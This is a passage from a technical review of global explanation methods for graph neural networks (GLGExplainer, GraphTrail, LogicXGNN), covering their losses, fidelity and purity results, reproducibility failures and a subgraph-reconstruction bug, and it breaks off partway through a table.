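To get a formula, GLGExplainer lists the concept vectors in a truth table alongside the E-LEN's predictions. Each row becomes a conjunction with a literal for every concept, and "or" joins the rows of the same class. On Mutagenicity, the two concepts were $P_1$, a cluster of nitro groups, and $P_0$, a cluster of everything else. The rows with class 0, the mutagens, gave $(P_1 \wedge \neg P_0) \vee (P_1 \wedge P_0)$, which Azzolin and colleagues simplify to $P_1$. The formula for class 1 was $P_0 \wedge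 \neg P_1$. In words, a molecule is mutagenic if PGExplainer finds a nitro group in it, and not mutagenic if PGExplainer finds only other things.

All the parts except PGExplainer learn together, by minimising one loss:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{surr}} + \lambda_1 L_{R1} + \lambda_2 L_{R2}$$

$$L_{\mathrm{surr}} = -y(1-p)^\gamma \log p - (1-y)\,p^\gamma \log(1-p)$$

$$L_{R1} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_{\bar G \in D} \|p_j - h(\bar G)\|^2, \qquad L_{R2} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{\bar G \in D} \min_{j} \|p_j - h(\bar G)\|^2$$

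Here $y$ is the GNN's prediction (0 or 1), $p$ is the probability that the E-LEN assigns to class 1, and $D$ is the set of all pieces. $L_{\mathrm{surr}}$ trains the E-LEN to agree with the GNN. The exponent $\gamma$, set to 2, makes training concentrate on hard graphs. When the GNN predicts class 1, for example, a graph with $p = 0.5$ has a weight of 0.25 and one with $p = 0.9$ has a weight of 0.01. $L_{R1}$ pulls every prototype towards at least one piece, so that no prototype is in an empty region. $L_{R2}$ pulls every piece towards at least one prototype, which tightens the clusters.

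Rounding would normally block training, because a small change in $h$ usually leaves a rounded value unchanged. GLGExplainer therefore uses the rounded values for predictions and the unrounded ones for computing gradients. When Azzolin and colleagues switched rounding off, the E-LEN still matched the GNN well, but the fidelity of the extracted formulas fell by more than half.

No term in the loss compares the pieces in a cluster as graphs. $L_{R2}$ comes closest, but it acts on embeddings, and $h$ can give similar embeddings to pieces that look different. Its weight is also only 0.00099, against 0.09 for $L_{R1}$. If two dissimilar patterns both indicate class 1, putting them in one cluster adds almost nothing to the loss.

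This happened on BAMultiShapes, where one of the six clusters, labeled "Mix" in the paper, contained pieces with at least two of the planted shapes. Such pieces occurred only in class 1, so this concept was enough to identify the class and appeared alone as a clause in the formula. A drawing of a joined house and grid would not match a graph with a joined wheel and grid, although both belong to the cluster. To make the published formula readable, the researchers replaced the concept by hand with the shape combinations it contained.

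### The subgraph comes last

GLGExplainer selects the subgraphs that users see after training and doesn't use them in the earlier steps. For each prototype, it displays the piece with the largest $d(p_j, h(\bar G))$, which is in effect the nearest of all the pieces.

Azzolin and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as "inherently faithful to the data domain" because every concept comes from local explanations, which are parts of real graphs. They contrast this with XGNN, which needs rules from an expert to keep its artificial graphs realistic. Copying every drawing from a real graph does rule out impossible subgraphs, but it doesn't ensure that the other members of the cluster contain the same subgraph, or that graphs without the concept lack it. Geng and colleagues accept that GLGExplainer's subgraphs are structurally valid but object that they are often "unrepresentative or trivial".

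Azzolin and colleagues also printed five random members of every cluster, so readers can judge how typical the chosen subgraph is. They did not measure how often the chosen subgraphs occur in the graphs that have the concept.

### The original results

GLGExplainer was tested on three datasets. The third, the Hospital Interaction Network (HIN), comes from wearable sensors that recorded face-to-face contacts in a geriatric ward in Lyon. Each of its 1,760 graphs shows the contacts around one person, and the GNN classifies that person as a doctor or a nurse. Fidelity and formula accuracy are means over five runs on the test set.

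| Dataset | Accuracy of the GNN | Concepts | Fidelity | Accuracy of the formulas | Concept purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 0.99 | 6 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.86 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| HIN | 0.86 | 4 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Even within the concept space, the headline fidelity score measures agreement between the GNN and the E-LEN, the neural network from which the formulas come, not between the GNN and the formulas. The paper scores the formulas against the true labels, and counts a graph as wrong if no class formula is true of it or if several are.

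*Concept purity* measures how uniform a cluster is. The researchers labelled every piece with the known motif that it matched, or "Others" if it matched none, and computed

$$\mathrm{purity}(C_i) = \frac{\text{number of pieces in } C_i \text{ with its most common label}}{|C_i|}$$

A cluster with eight houses and two grids has a purity of 0.8. The values in the table are averages over the clusters from the best of the five runs.

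Purity depends heavily on the labels. On Mutagenicity, a cluster of chains, ring fragments and single bonds is 100% pure if none of them matches a known motif, because they all have the label "Others". The perfect score shows that GLGExplainer separated the nitro groups from everything else, but not that one drawing could represent the "Others" cluster.

The paper also includes an experiment on the number of prototypes, which shows how little fidelity depends on purity. These are the scores on validation data:

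| Prototypes | BAMultiShapes fidelity | BAMultiShapes purity | HIN fidelity | HIN purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

With two prototypes on BAMultiShapes, fewer than half the pieces in an average cluster share a label, yet fidelity is only two points below its maximum. Clusters of unrelated shapes can still separate the classes, which is what the E-LEN needs. Azzolin and colleagues sensibly used both measures to choose the number of prototypes, because fidelity alone would have given them little reason to go beyond two.

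They also suggest that fidelity could serve as a proxy for the quality of local explanations, which is hard to measure directly. A low score may well indicate bad local explanations, because the E-LEN can't predict the class if they carry no information about it. But the table makes it doubtful that a high score indicates good ones.

### How a formula exposed a mistake in the network

The best result in the paper concerns graphs with all three shapes. These belong to class 0, but GLGExplainer's formula put them in class 1. When the researchers checked the GNN on its training data, it had misclassified all of these graphs. Its accuracy was 100% on graphs with no shapes, only a house or only a wheel, 85% on those with only a grid, and at least 98% on those with each pair of shapes. The GNN had apparently learned "two or more shapes" instead of "exactly two", and the formula reproduced the error.

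An explainer that had only rediscovered the labelling rule would have put these graphs in class 0. The scores on the training data also suggest that the formulas followed the GNN rather than that rule, since their fidelity (0.96) was higher than their accuracy on the true labels (0.92). The GNN's test accuracy of 99% did not reveal the error because the test set contained no graphs with three shapes.

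This is good evidence that a rule in the concept space can describe a network's behaviour, including its mistakes. It is weaker evidence that users could find such mistakes unaided, because the researchers had to inspect the clusters and rewrite "Mix" before the published formula was readable, and they knew the correct formula to compare it with.

### GLG-iso: testing the rule on its subgraphs

Armgaan and colleagues were the first to test the subgraphs GLGExplainer shows users, in their paper on GraphTrail, a competing method. They evaluated each formula in two versions, GLG and GLG-iso. GLG, the ordinary version, decides which concepts a graph has by running PGExplainer, embedding the resulting subgraphs and finding the nearest clusters. GLG-iso replaces each cluster with the subgraph nearest to its prototype and counts a concept as present only if the graph contains that subgraph. The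 two scores therefore measure the same formula's concept-space fidelity and subgraph fidelity. The table gives means and standard deviations over three random seeds.

| Dataset | GLG | GLG-iso | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 0.48 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 48 |
| MUTAG | 0.74 ± 0.10 | 0.61 ± 0.20 | 13 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.53 ± 0.06 | 9 |
| NCI1 | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.49 ± 0.05 | 8 |

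Fidelity fell on all four datasets, though the sizes of the smaller drops are uncertain. The MUTAG test set has only about 38 molecules, so a 13-point drop is about five molecules, and the scores there varied widely between seeds. The gap between the two fidelities can't exceed the share of graphs on which the clusters and drawings disagree, so they disagreed on at least 48% of the BAMultiShapes graphs and at least 9% of the Mutagenicity molecules.

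The zero on BAMultiShapes is surprising because even a rule that gave every graph the same class would agree with the GNN on all the graphs in that class. To score zero, the formulas must have been wrong every time or, more plausibly, have returned no class or both classes for nearly every graph. Armgaan and colleagues don't explain the score, but they report that the extracted concepts did not resemble the planted shapes and that two of the clusters were empty. The piece nearest to an empty cluster's prototype necessarily belongs to another cluster. The rule was also poor to begin with, since 0.48 is no better than chance.

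Armgaan and colleagues blame the drops on impure clusters, which a single example can't represent. That is probably much of the cause, but GLG-iso also searches the whole graph for concepts, while GLG searches only the pieces that PGExplainer highlighted. If a molecule contains a nitro group that PGExplainer did not highlight, GLG marks the concept absent and GLG-iso marks it present, however pure the cluster is. A third version that searched only the highlighted pieces for the drawing would separate the two causes.

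GraphTrail also shows users subgraphs in place of its internal concepts, but Armgaan and colleagues measured fidelity on the subgraphs only for GLGExplainer. They therefore compared GraphTrail's concept-space fidelity with both of GLGExplainer's scores. Geng and colleagues later tested both methods on the subgraphs each method shows users, and GLGExplainer's data-grounded fidelity was below 40% on every dataset for which it found rules.

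### Why the scores did not reproduce

Both later teams measured much lower fidelity than the original paper reported, even without the subgraph test. The GNNs they explained were also different, so the table includes each GNN's accuracy.

| Dataset | Azzolin and colleagues | Armgaan and colleagues | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 0.96 (GNN accuracy 0.99) | 0.48 (0.94) | 0.58 (0.81) |
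| Mutagenicity | 0.81 (0.86) | 0.62 (0.77) | 0.62 (0.79) |
| NCI1 | not tested | 0.57 (0.77) | 0.58 (0.71) |

Armgaan and colleagues attribute the original Mutagenicity score partly to "test data leakage". The public PGExplainer code trains only on molecules that contain a nitro group (NO₂) or an amine group (NH₂), two motifs associated with mutagenicity, which biases the local explanations towards those motifs. When all the training molecules were included, PGExplainer produced more varied explanations and GLGExplainer's performance fell. The problem described in the appendix is closer to leaking the answer than to leakage in the usual sense, where test examples end up in the training data, because the code selects molecules by the same motifs that the explainer is supposed to discover. The original paper discloses that it chose the threshold by its match with known motifs, which has a similar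 effect.

This can't explain the gap on BAMultiShapes, where it is largest. For that dataset, Azzolin and colleagues trained PGExplainer on the ordinary training set and picked the threshold without reference to the planted shapes. Armgaan and colleagues report that they could not recreate the published local explanations despite extensive tuning, that the PGExplainer settings were not transparent, and that the original researchers did not answer an email. The complaint about settings is only partly fair, because the original paper's appendix lists several for BAMultiShapes, including the learning rate and the number of training epochs.

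They also drew random members from their clusters. In one run on MUTAG, five members drawn for the mutagenic or non-mutagenic class included four different types of graph. In another run, similar graphs appeared in both classes. The clusters look much more mixed than the purities of 0.87 and 1.00 in the original paper suggest, but the two findings aren't directly comparable because Armgaan and colleagues judged by eye whether the subgraphs looked alike, while purity is calculated from labels and all unrecognised pieces are treated as the same.

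Geng and colleagues had more success contacting GLGExplainer's developers, and their notes suggest a simpler reason for much of the trouble. The public code loads a file of precomputed local explanations but does not include the program that generated them, so anyone who wants to explain a new network or dataset has to run and tune PGExplainer separately. Geng and colleagues did this with the developers' guidance and found that the results depended heavily on settings and random seeds. The developers confirmed that they had also struggled to reproduce results consistently and blamed "high stochasticity" in training.

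In the original paper, by contrast, fidelity on BAMultiShapes varied by only about three points over five runs. The code suggests that those runs all started from the same precomputed file. If so, the spread does not include any variation in PGExplainer itself.

The reproduction by Geng and colleagues also has problems. GLGExplainer needs outside knowledge to turn clusters of pieces into readable concepts, and Geng and colleagues used concepts learned by LogicXGNN, their own competing method. They also describe their scores as largely consistent with the original paper's, although their 58% and 62% are far below the original 96% and 81%. Their scores do agree with those of Armgaan and colleagues.

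Differences between the GNNs probably explain some of the gap, since a network that makes more mistakes may follow a less tidy rule. But Armgaan and colleagues got 0.48 on BAMultiShapes with a network that was 94% accurate. They got 0.93 with another network that was only 50% accurate. A network with 50% accuracy on a two-class task may be giving almost every graph the same class, and a rule that does the same will match it.

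Most of the evidence suggests that GLGExplainer's main weakness is the local explanations it relies on. Given a clean set of explanation subgraphs, it found a formula accurate enough to reveal a mistake in the network. When other teams generated the subgraphs afresh, the clusters became mixed and even concept-space fidelity dropped. Lu and colleagues likewise call the final logic "highly dependent on the quality of the local explainer". Armgaan and colleagues add that a local explainer works on one graph at a time, without information about the patterns the network uses across the dataset, so better tuning might not be enough.

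## Concepts made from computation trees: GraphTrail

Armgaan and colleagues built GraphTrail's concepts from the network's own calculations, so it does not need a local explainer. Each concept is a computation tree, and a graph has the concept if at least one of its nodes has that tree. On every dataset they tried, GraphTrail's rules agreed with the network more often than GLGExplainer's did, and a second team later got similar scores. In the last step, GraphTrail replaces each tree with a subgraph for the user. This causes problems because different subgraphs can produce the same tree, and a fault in the public code also put atom types on the wrong atoms.

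### Why trees make natural concepts

Two lemmas in the paper justify the choice. They amount to the earlier point that a node's tree determines its embedding, so a list of a graph's trees, repeats included, contains all the information the network uses to classify the graph.

The list is also short because a molecule of 30 atoms has only 30 trees, one per atom, although it can have over a billion subgraphs. The molecules in Mutagenicity have about 131,000 atoms in total, so there are at most that many candidate concepts, and fewer once duplicates are merged. Finding the duplicates is fast because trees, unlike graphs in general, have a linear-time isomorphism test. GraphTrail writes each tree as a string of node labels in depth-first order, with a mark for every step back towards the root. The branches have no natural order, so one tree can give several strings, and GraphTrail keeps the one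 that comes first in a fixed sorting order. Two trees are isomorphic exactly when these strings match.

Equal trees guarantee equal embeddings, but different trees can have equal or nearly equal embeddings too. Suppose a network detects a nitrogen with two oxygens in its first layer and passes that information on. All the networks that Armgaan and colleagues explained had three layers, so GraphTrail used trees of depth three. The nitrogen's tree therefore changes with any change in the atoms up to three bonds away, and the same nitro group could appear in dozens of different trees. GraphTrail treats each tree as a separate concept, although the network may respond to all of them alike.

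The method also requires discrete node features. If every node had its own temperature reading, hardly any two trees would match, and most concepts would occur in just one graph. *GnnXemplar*, a later paper by two of GraphTrail's developers, left GraphTrail out of its comparisons because of this requirement.

### How GraphTrail ranks the trees

GraphTrail first converts each graph into a vector of counts, with one entry for every distinct tree in the dataset. The O–N–O fragment from the earlier GCN example has two distinct trees of depth one: an oxygen attached to a nitrogen, which occurs twice, and a nitrogen attached to two oxygens, which occurs once. Its count vector is (2, 1).

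The next step is to find out which trees matter to the network, using Shapley values. The "players" are the distinct trees. For any set $S$ of trees, GraphTrail lets only the nodes whose trees are in $S$ contribute to pooling, and measures how well the network then does on the whole dataset $D$:

$$V(S) = \sum_{G \in D} \log \Phi(G^S)_{y(G)}$$

Here $\Phi(G^S)_{y(G)}$ is the probability that the network gives to the true class $y(G)$ when it pools only the nodes in $S$. The Shapley value of tree $i$, out of $m$ distinct trees, is its average effect on this score:

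$$\psi_i = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\big]$$

The fraction weights the sets as if the trees joined one at a time in random order. The example of the O–N–O fragment, with mean pooling and the output weights used earlier, has only four sets.

| Trees included | Pooled vector | Probability of "mutagenic" | $V$ if the true class is mutagenic | $V$ if it is not |
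|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Oxygen tree | (1/3, 1) | 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Nitrogen tree | (1/3, 1/3) | 66% | −0.41 | −1.08 |
| Both | (2/3, 4/3) | 66% | −0.41 | −1.08 |

If the molecule really is mutagenic, adding the nitrogen tree raises $V$ by 0.28 whether or not the oxygen tree is already there, so the nitrogen tree's Shapley value is 0.28 and the oxygen tree's is zero. The oxygens can still matter, because the nitrogen's embedding already contains information about them. The Shapley value measures what a node's embedding adds at the pooling step, not what would happen if the atom were missing.

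The last column shows a more serious problem. If the same molecule is not mutagenic, the nitrogen tree's Shapley value becomes −0.39, although the network's calculation hasn't changed. GraphTrail selects the trees with the highest values, so it favours trees that help the network predict correctly over those that cause mistakes. An explanation of the network should cover both. A simple remedy would be to use the network's predicted class instead of the true class, and Armgaan and colleagues note that other accuracy measures could serve as the value function.

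Shapley values are normally expensive, since $m$ trees form $2^m$ sets. GraphTrail samples some of the sets and fits a weighted linear model to their scores, a standard approximation called Kernel SHAP, which gives very small and very large sets the most weight. Each score is cheap to compute because a tree always has the same embedding. GraphTrail calculates the embedding $h_i$ of each tree once and stores it. If $C_G[i]$ is the number of times tree $i$ occurs in $G$, the pooled vectors are

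$$h_G^S = \sum_{i \in S} C_G[i]\,h_i \ \ \text{(sum)}, \qquad h_G^S = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i \in S} C_G[i]\,h_i \ \ \text{(mean)}$$

where $|V|$ is the number of nodes in the graph. This takes a few table lookups instead of a new round of message passing. It is still the slowest part of the method, so the paper also describes a faster version, GraphTrail-S, that computes the Shapley values on a sample of the training graphs with the same class proportions.

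### Searching for a formula

GraphTrail keeps the $k$ trees with the highest Shapley values and looks for a Boolean formula over them for each class. The technique is *symbolic regression*, a search for a short expression that fits a set of data. The formulas may use "and", "or", "not" and "exclusive or" (XOR, written $\oplus$), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The search minimises

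$$L(f_c) = \mathrm{Error}(f_c) + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{Complexity}(f_c)$$

The error is the number of graphs on which the formula for class $c$ disagrees with the network, so this stage does use the network's predictions and not the true labels. The complexity is the number of operators and variables in the formula. Suppose adding "$\vee\, F$" to a formula would remove six disagreements. It would also add one operator and one variable, raising the complexity by 2, so the change lowers the objective if $\alpha$ is below 3.

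There are too many possible formulas to try them all, so GraphTrail uses PySR, which evolves several populations of random formulas. PySR repeatedly picks the best formula from a small group and either alters a random part of it or swaps parts with another good formula. The new formulas replace the oldest ones.

XOR makes some formulas much shorter. The exact rule for BAMultiShapes, that a graph has exactly two of the three shapes, has a complexity of 20 in the form with three conjunctions given earlier. With XOR it can be written as

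$$\neg(H \oplus W \oplus G) \wedge (H \vee W \vee G)$$

which has a complexity of 12. It works because $H \oplus W \oplus G$ is true when the number of shapes is odd, so the first half requires an even number and the second half excludes zero. Few readers would see "exactly two" in this formula. The complexity penalty rewards brevity, which isn't always the same as readability, and Geng and colleagues argue that rules in disjunctive normal form are easier to read than GraphTrail's.

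Another limitation, which Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge, is that the formulas don't include how often a tree occurs. GraphTrail uses the counts in the count vectors to compute Shapley values, but a concept in the final rule is either present or absent. The default networks in the experiments used sum pooling, where two copies of a tree contribute twice as much as one. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use rules with conditions such as "this pattern occurs at least twice", but their system replaces the neural network rather than explaining an existing one.

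### Fidelity in the concept space

The table gives the main results, averaged over three random seeds. For the fourth column, Armgaan and colleagues picked the trees at random instead of by Shapley value.

| Dataset | GraphTrail | GLGExplainer | GraphTrail with random trees | GraphTrail's accuracy on the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 0.87 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.02 | 0.54 ± 0.03 | 0.83 |
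| MUTAG | 0.82 ± 0.09 | 0.74 ± 0.10 | 0.68 ± 0.04 | 0.72 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.72 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.55 ± 0.01 | 0.65 |
| NCI1 | 0.72 ± 0.02 | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.54 ± 0.02 | 0.67 |

GraphTrail clearly outperforms GLGExplainer on three of the four datasets. On MUTAG, its lead is about three molecules in a test set of 38, well within the variation between seeds. GraphTrail's scores on BAMultiShapes and Mutagenicity are lower than those the GLGExplainer paper originally reported for its method, so GraphTrail's advantage there depends on later measurements of GLGExplainer. GraphTrail's results are easier to reproduce than GLGExplainer's. When Geng and colleagues ran GraphTrail's public code on newly trained networks, its concept-space fidelity was 85% on BAMultiShapes, 74% on Mutagenicity and 69% on NCI1.

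The rules agree with the network more often than with the true labels on every dataset. This is reassuring, given that GraphTrail ranks its trees by how much they help the network predict the true labels. The final search evidently recovers some of the network's behaviour, although it can only use trees that passed the first stage.

Choosing trees by Shapley value instead of at random adds between 14 and 32 points. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because many trees of depth three probably occur in only a few graphs, and a rule made of rare trees gives little information about the other graphs. A comparison with the most common trees would have shown more clearly what the Shapley values contribute.

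Fidelity rises with $k$, the number of trees the search can use, and levels off at about 50 on most of the datasets. The researchers tried values from 5 to 200 and recommend starting low and raising $k$ until accuracy stops improving. Fifty trees is a lot for datasets whose known rules involve three shapes or eight toxic groups. This is probably partly because one pattern is split into many trees, so a rule about nitro groups would need a separate tree for each common set of surroundings.

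GraphTrail also scored higher than GLGExplainer with each of three network architectures and three pooling methods. The margin was smallest with maximum pooling: one point on Mutagenicity and four on NCI1. GraphTrail's fidelity of 1.00 on BAMultiShapes with a graph attention network means little, because that network is 50% accurate. GLGExplainer scored 0.93 on the same network.

In another experiment, Armgaan and colleagues reduced the training data to as little as 5%, which is about seven molecules for MUTAG, and fidelity fell only slightly.

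### From a tree back to a subgraph

Chemists don't think in computation trees, so after the search, GraphTrail replaces each tree in the formula with the L-hop neighbourhood that most often generates it in the dataset. This loses nothing if only one neighbourhood generates the tree, but if several do, as with the triangle and the six-carbon ring, the formula shows only the most common one.

Their carbons have the same tree at depth two, as explained earlier, and also at depth three, where the tree has 15 nodes. Exactly six all-carbon neighbourhoods generate the depth-three tree: rings of three, four, five, six and seven carbons, and an open chain of seven carbons seen from its middle atom. (A ring of eight or more also looks like the open chain, because three steps in each direction don't reach all the way round.)

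Suppose 900 atoms in a dataset have this tree, with 700 in six-carbon rings, 150 in five-carbon rings and 50 in chains. GraphTrail would show the six-carbon ring, which is the best single choice but is wrong for the other 200 atoms. A molecule whose only ring has five carbons would have the concept without containing the subgraph shown.

The most frequent neighbourhood isn't always the one found in the most molecules, either. If GraphTrail counts neighbourhoods by atom, which is the natural reading of the paper, a six-carbon ring counts six times and a triangle only three. A dataset with 200 triangles and 110 six-carbon rings would then have 600 atoms in triangles and 660 in six-carbon rings. The user would see the six-carbon ring, although triangles are almost twice as common.

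More layers do not solve the problem. *Boosting the Cycle Counting Power of Graph Neural Networks with I$^2$-GNNs* (2022) gives a general version of this example, in which no message-passing network can distinguish two separate rings of $L$ nodes from one ring of $2L$ nodes. With $L = 3$, these are two triangles and a six-node ring. Each graph has six nodes, and all twelve nodes have the same tree at every depth. The pooled vectors are therefore identical, so the network must give both graphs the same class even though only one contains a triangle.

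### Different subgraphs, the same fidelity

Armgaan and colleagues discuss this problem at the end of their paper. They argue that any formula over subgraphs keeps the same fidelity if each subgraph is replaced with another that produces the same computation trees. A rule about six-carbon rings could therefore become a rule about triangles with no loss of fidelity.

The argument is sound for concept-space fidelity, which doesn't depend on the subgraphs. The number of equivalent explanations grows quickly with the number of trees in the formula. If a formula used five trees and each had six possible neighbourhoods, there would be $6^5 = 7{,}776$ ways to illustrate it, all with the same concept-space fidelity.

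It fails for subgraph fidelity, which would usually drop if triangles replaced the six-carbon rings in a dataset with few triangles. Choosing the most frequent neighbourhood is therefore sensible, and subgraph fidelity can measure how well this works.

But a higher score for the six-carbon ring would reflect only how common the ring is in the dataset, since both versions of the rule describe the same calculation. Saying that the network "uses" the six-carbon ring implies that it would respond differently to a triangle. For these carbons it would not, because their embeddings are the same in both. GraphTrail's evidence supports only the weaker claim that the network's prediction goes with the presence of a certain tree, which in this dataset usually comes from a six-carbon ring. A drawing of the ring could mislead a chemist who wants to change the prediction by opening it, since a long enough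 open chain has the same tree.

The ambiguity is worse for some patterns than for others. A claim that the network uses a nitro group is much safer than a claim that it uses a ring, because a nitro group is a star, and message-passing networks can count stars, at least if extra edges among the matched nodes are allowed. *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* (2020) proves that these networks can't count any connected pattern of three or more nodes if matches with such edges are excluded. Taken literally, this rules out even the nitro group, because a network couldn't be relied on to distinguish an O–N–O whose oxygens are bonded to each other from one whose oxygens aren't. But the proof constructs a pair of graphs that the network confuses, and such pairs may never occur in real data. The oxygens of a nitro group, for example, are not bonded to each other.

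Armgaan and colleagues describe the choice between subgraphs and trees as a "dilemma between interpretability and faithfulness". Few people could read the trees, but a display could show several of the neighbourhoods that generate each tree and how often each neighbourhood occurs. For the 900 atoms above, a user would see the six-carbon ring at 78%, the five-carbon ring at 17% and the chain at 6%, and would know that the concept isn't specific to one kind of ring.

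### Containing a subgraph and having that neighbourhood

A standard subgraph search would not reproduce GraphTrail's concepts, even if only one neighbourhood generated each tree. A graph has a concept when some node's *entire* neighbourhood, out to three steps, produces the concept's tree, but a subgraph search ignores the atoms around the match.

The difference appears in simple organic molecules. The tree from the last example was illustrated by a six-carbon ring. If we consider only carbon atoms and ignore bond types, benzene is a ring of six carbons, toluene has one extra carbon attached to the ring, and xylene has two, attached at different positions.

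| Molecule | Some atom has the tree | Contains the six-carbon ring |
|---|---|---|
| Benzene | Yes | Yes |
| Toluene | Yes | Yes |
| Xylene | No | Yes |
| Cyclopropane (a triangle) | Yes | No |
| Heptane (a chain of seven) | Yes | No |

Toluene still has the concept because of one ring atom, directly opposite the extra carbon. The attachment point is three steps from that atom, at the edge of its tree, and the extra carbon is four steps away, outside it. The extra carbon appears in the tree of every other ring atom. In xylene, no atom is opposite both attachment points, so the concept disappears although the ring is intact.

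The errors in the last three rows have two causes. Cyclopropane and heptane have the concept without the ring because different neighbourhoods can generate the same tree. Xylene has the ring but lacks the concept, because the search allows extra atoms to be attached. Showing more neighbourhoods would correct only the first kind of error. To correct the second, the user would have to look for an atom whose surroundings match the drawing exactly, with nothing else attached within three bonds. GraphTrail's drawings don't show this condition, so a chemist who saw a plain six-carbon ring would naturally assume that xylene qualifies.

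Geng and colleagues tested GraphTrail on its subgraphs using an ordinary subgraph search. A user would probably apply the drawings the same way, but this choice means some of the lost fidelity comes from the matching rule and would remain even if every drawing were correct.

### Atom types on the wrong atoms

The public code also had a problem unrelated to the limits of message passing. Geng and colleagues traced GraphTrail's chemically impossible subgraphs to a function called `dfs`, which turns a tree back into a graph. The function combines two versions of the same tree. One contains the atom types, and the other numbers the atoms to show when two nodes of the tree are the same atom. The function assigns atom types by matching positions in the two lists of nodes, but the lists are not always in the same order.

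For example, if one version lists the atoms in a chain as carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and the other lists the types as carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, the reconstructed chain has the right shape but the wrong labels, with hydrogen in the middle and bonded twice. In larger structures, the same mistake can put a hydrogen atom into a ring.

Geng and colleagues, who developed a competing method, report that GraphTrail's developers acknowledged the problem as a bug in private correspondence. The function contains a comment that begins "! Incorrect" and describes the assumption about node order, though the printed extract doesn't show when the comment was added. According to Geng and colleagues, the developers also confirmed that the subgraphs vary from one random seed to another while the fidelity stays stable, and that they had redrawn the subgraphs in their paper by hand to avoid such errors. Geng and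 colleagues write that the redrawing was stated "in the paper", but the GraphTrail paper does not mention it.

The redrawing matters because the drawings are the evidence for GraphTrail's chemical findings. Armgaan and colleagues report that the Mutagenicity formula included six of the eight known toxic groups, among them aromatic nitro groups and fused aromatic rings. Two of the six did not appear explicitly and were counted only as possible extensions of structures that did. On BAMultiShapes, the concepts included the house and the grid but not the full rule. These findings may well be correct, since a careful person could work out the right atom types from the tree. But readers can't check this from the figures, and anyone who runs the public code on a new dataset gets the uncorrected drawings.

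The fault doesn't affect the formula or its concept-space fidelity, because GraphTrail computes both before it draws anything. With correct labels, every drawing would be a real neighbourhood from the dataset, so the impossible molecules would disappear. But the triangle would still have the same computation tree as the six-carbon ring, and a search for the ring would still match xylene.

Geng and colleagues tested GraphTrail's code as it was, so it is hard to say how much of its poor performance on subgraphs comes from the fault. They list no node features for IMDB, so unless the experiment added some, there were no labels to misplace. Yet GraphTrail's data-grounded fidelity on that dataset was 31 points below its concept-space fidelity. Wrong atom types can't explain that gap, though some of it may come from differences in how the two scores treat class sizes and conflicting rules. Testing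 GraphTrail with the function repaired would show how much the fault lowers its performance on the molecular datasets.

Armgaan and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply or a correction. In September 2025 their code page listed 11 commits and no formal releases, and the user instructions did not mention the fault. *GnnXemplar*, published the same month, takes a different approach to explaining predictions for single nodes. A language model writes a rule about a node's features and neighbours as a short program, then translates it into plain English. The rule applies directly to the data, so there is no tree to turn back into a subgraph.

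## Predicates made from node neighbourhoods: LogicXGNN

GraphTrail looks for a subgraph only after it has learned the rule, and several subgraphs may fit the same concept. LogicXGNN, which Geng and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, makes the subgraph's shape part of the concept. Its concepts are *predicates*, true-or-false tests on a single node. A node passes if its neighbourhood has a certain shape and certain entries of its embedding are above or below fixed thresholds. LogicXGNN then uses decision trees to combine the predicates into class rules and to describe each predicate in terms of node features. This design prevents impossible subgraphs and conflicting class rules, but the predicates do not always match the distinctions that the network makes.

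### Two conditions on a node

For the condition on shape, LogicXGNN runs the Weisfeiler-Lehman colour test on the node's L-hop neighbourhood, ignoring all features, and converts the result to a short string, or hash. Neighbourhoods with the same shape always have the same hash, whatever atoms they contain.

The condition on the embedding comes from a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a class. LogicXGNN trains this tree to predict the network's class from the graph embedding, and each question compares one entry of the embedding with a threshold. Geng and colleagues found that a few entries are often enough to match the network's accuracy, so they keep only the most informative ones, from a tree that is at least 95% accurate. They then apply the same thresholds to the embeddings of single nodes. If $T_k$ is the threshold for entry $k$, the node's code has a 1 or a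 0 for each of these entries:

$$I_k(h_v^L) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h_v^L[k] \ge T_k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A predicate is a pair of one hash and one code. With three informative entries there are eight possible codes, so each shape can give up to eight predicates. LogicXGNN records every pair that occurs at a node in the training graphs. A graph has a predicate if at least one of its nodes does.

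An earlier version of the paper, *Extracting Interpretable Logic Rules from Graph Neural Networks* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), trained this decision tree on the true labels. The published version uses the network's predictions, which is better for explaining a network that makes mistakes.

The paper illustrates the method with five small graphs. Each node has two features, its degree (the number of neighbours) and a type, A or B. The network has one layer, so neighbourhoods extend one step. It classifies all five graphs correctly. The decision tree uses only one entry of the graph embedding, with a threshold of 0.18.

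| Graph | Shape | Mean of the chosen entry | Class | Predicates present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A centre with three leaves | 0.125 | 0 | $p_1, p_2, p_4$ |
| G2 | A centre with four leaves | 0.120 | 0 | $p_1, p_5$ |
| G3 | Two joined centres with two leaves each | 0.117 | 0 | $p_1, p_2, p_4$ |
| G4 | A triangle with one leaf | 0.295 | 1 | $p_1, p_3, p_4$ |
| G5 | A triangle with two leaves on one corner | 0.272 | 1 | $p_1, p_2, p_3, p_6$ |

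The nodes of these graphs have six different pairs of hash and code:

| Predicate | Neighbours of the node | Code |
|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | One | 0 |
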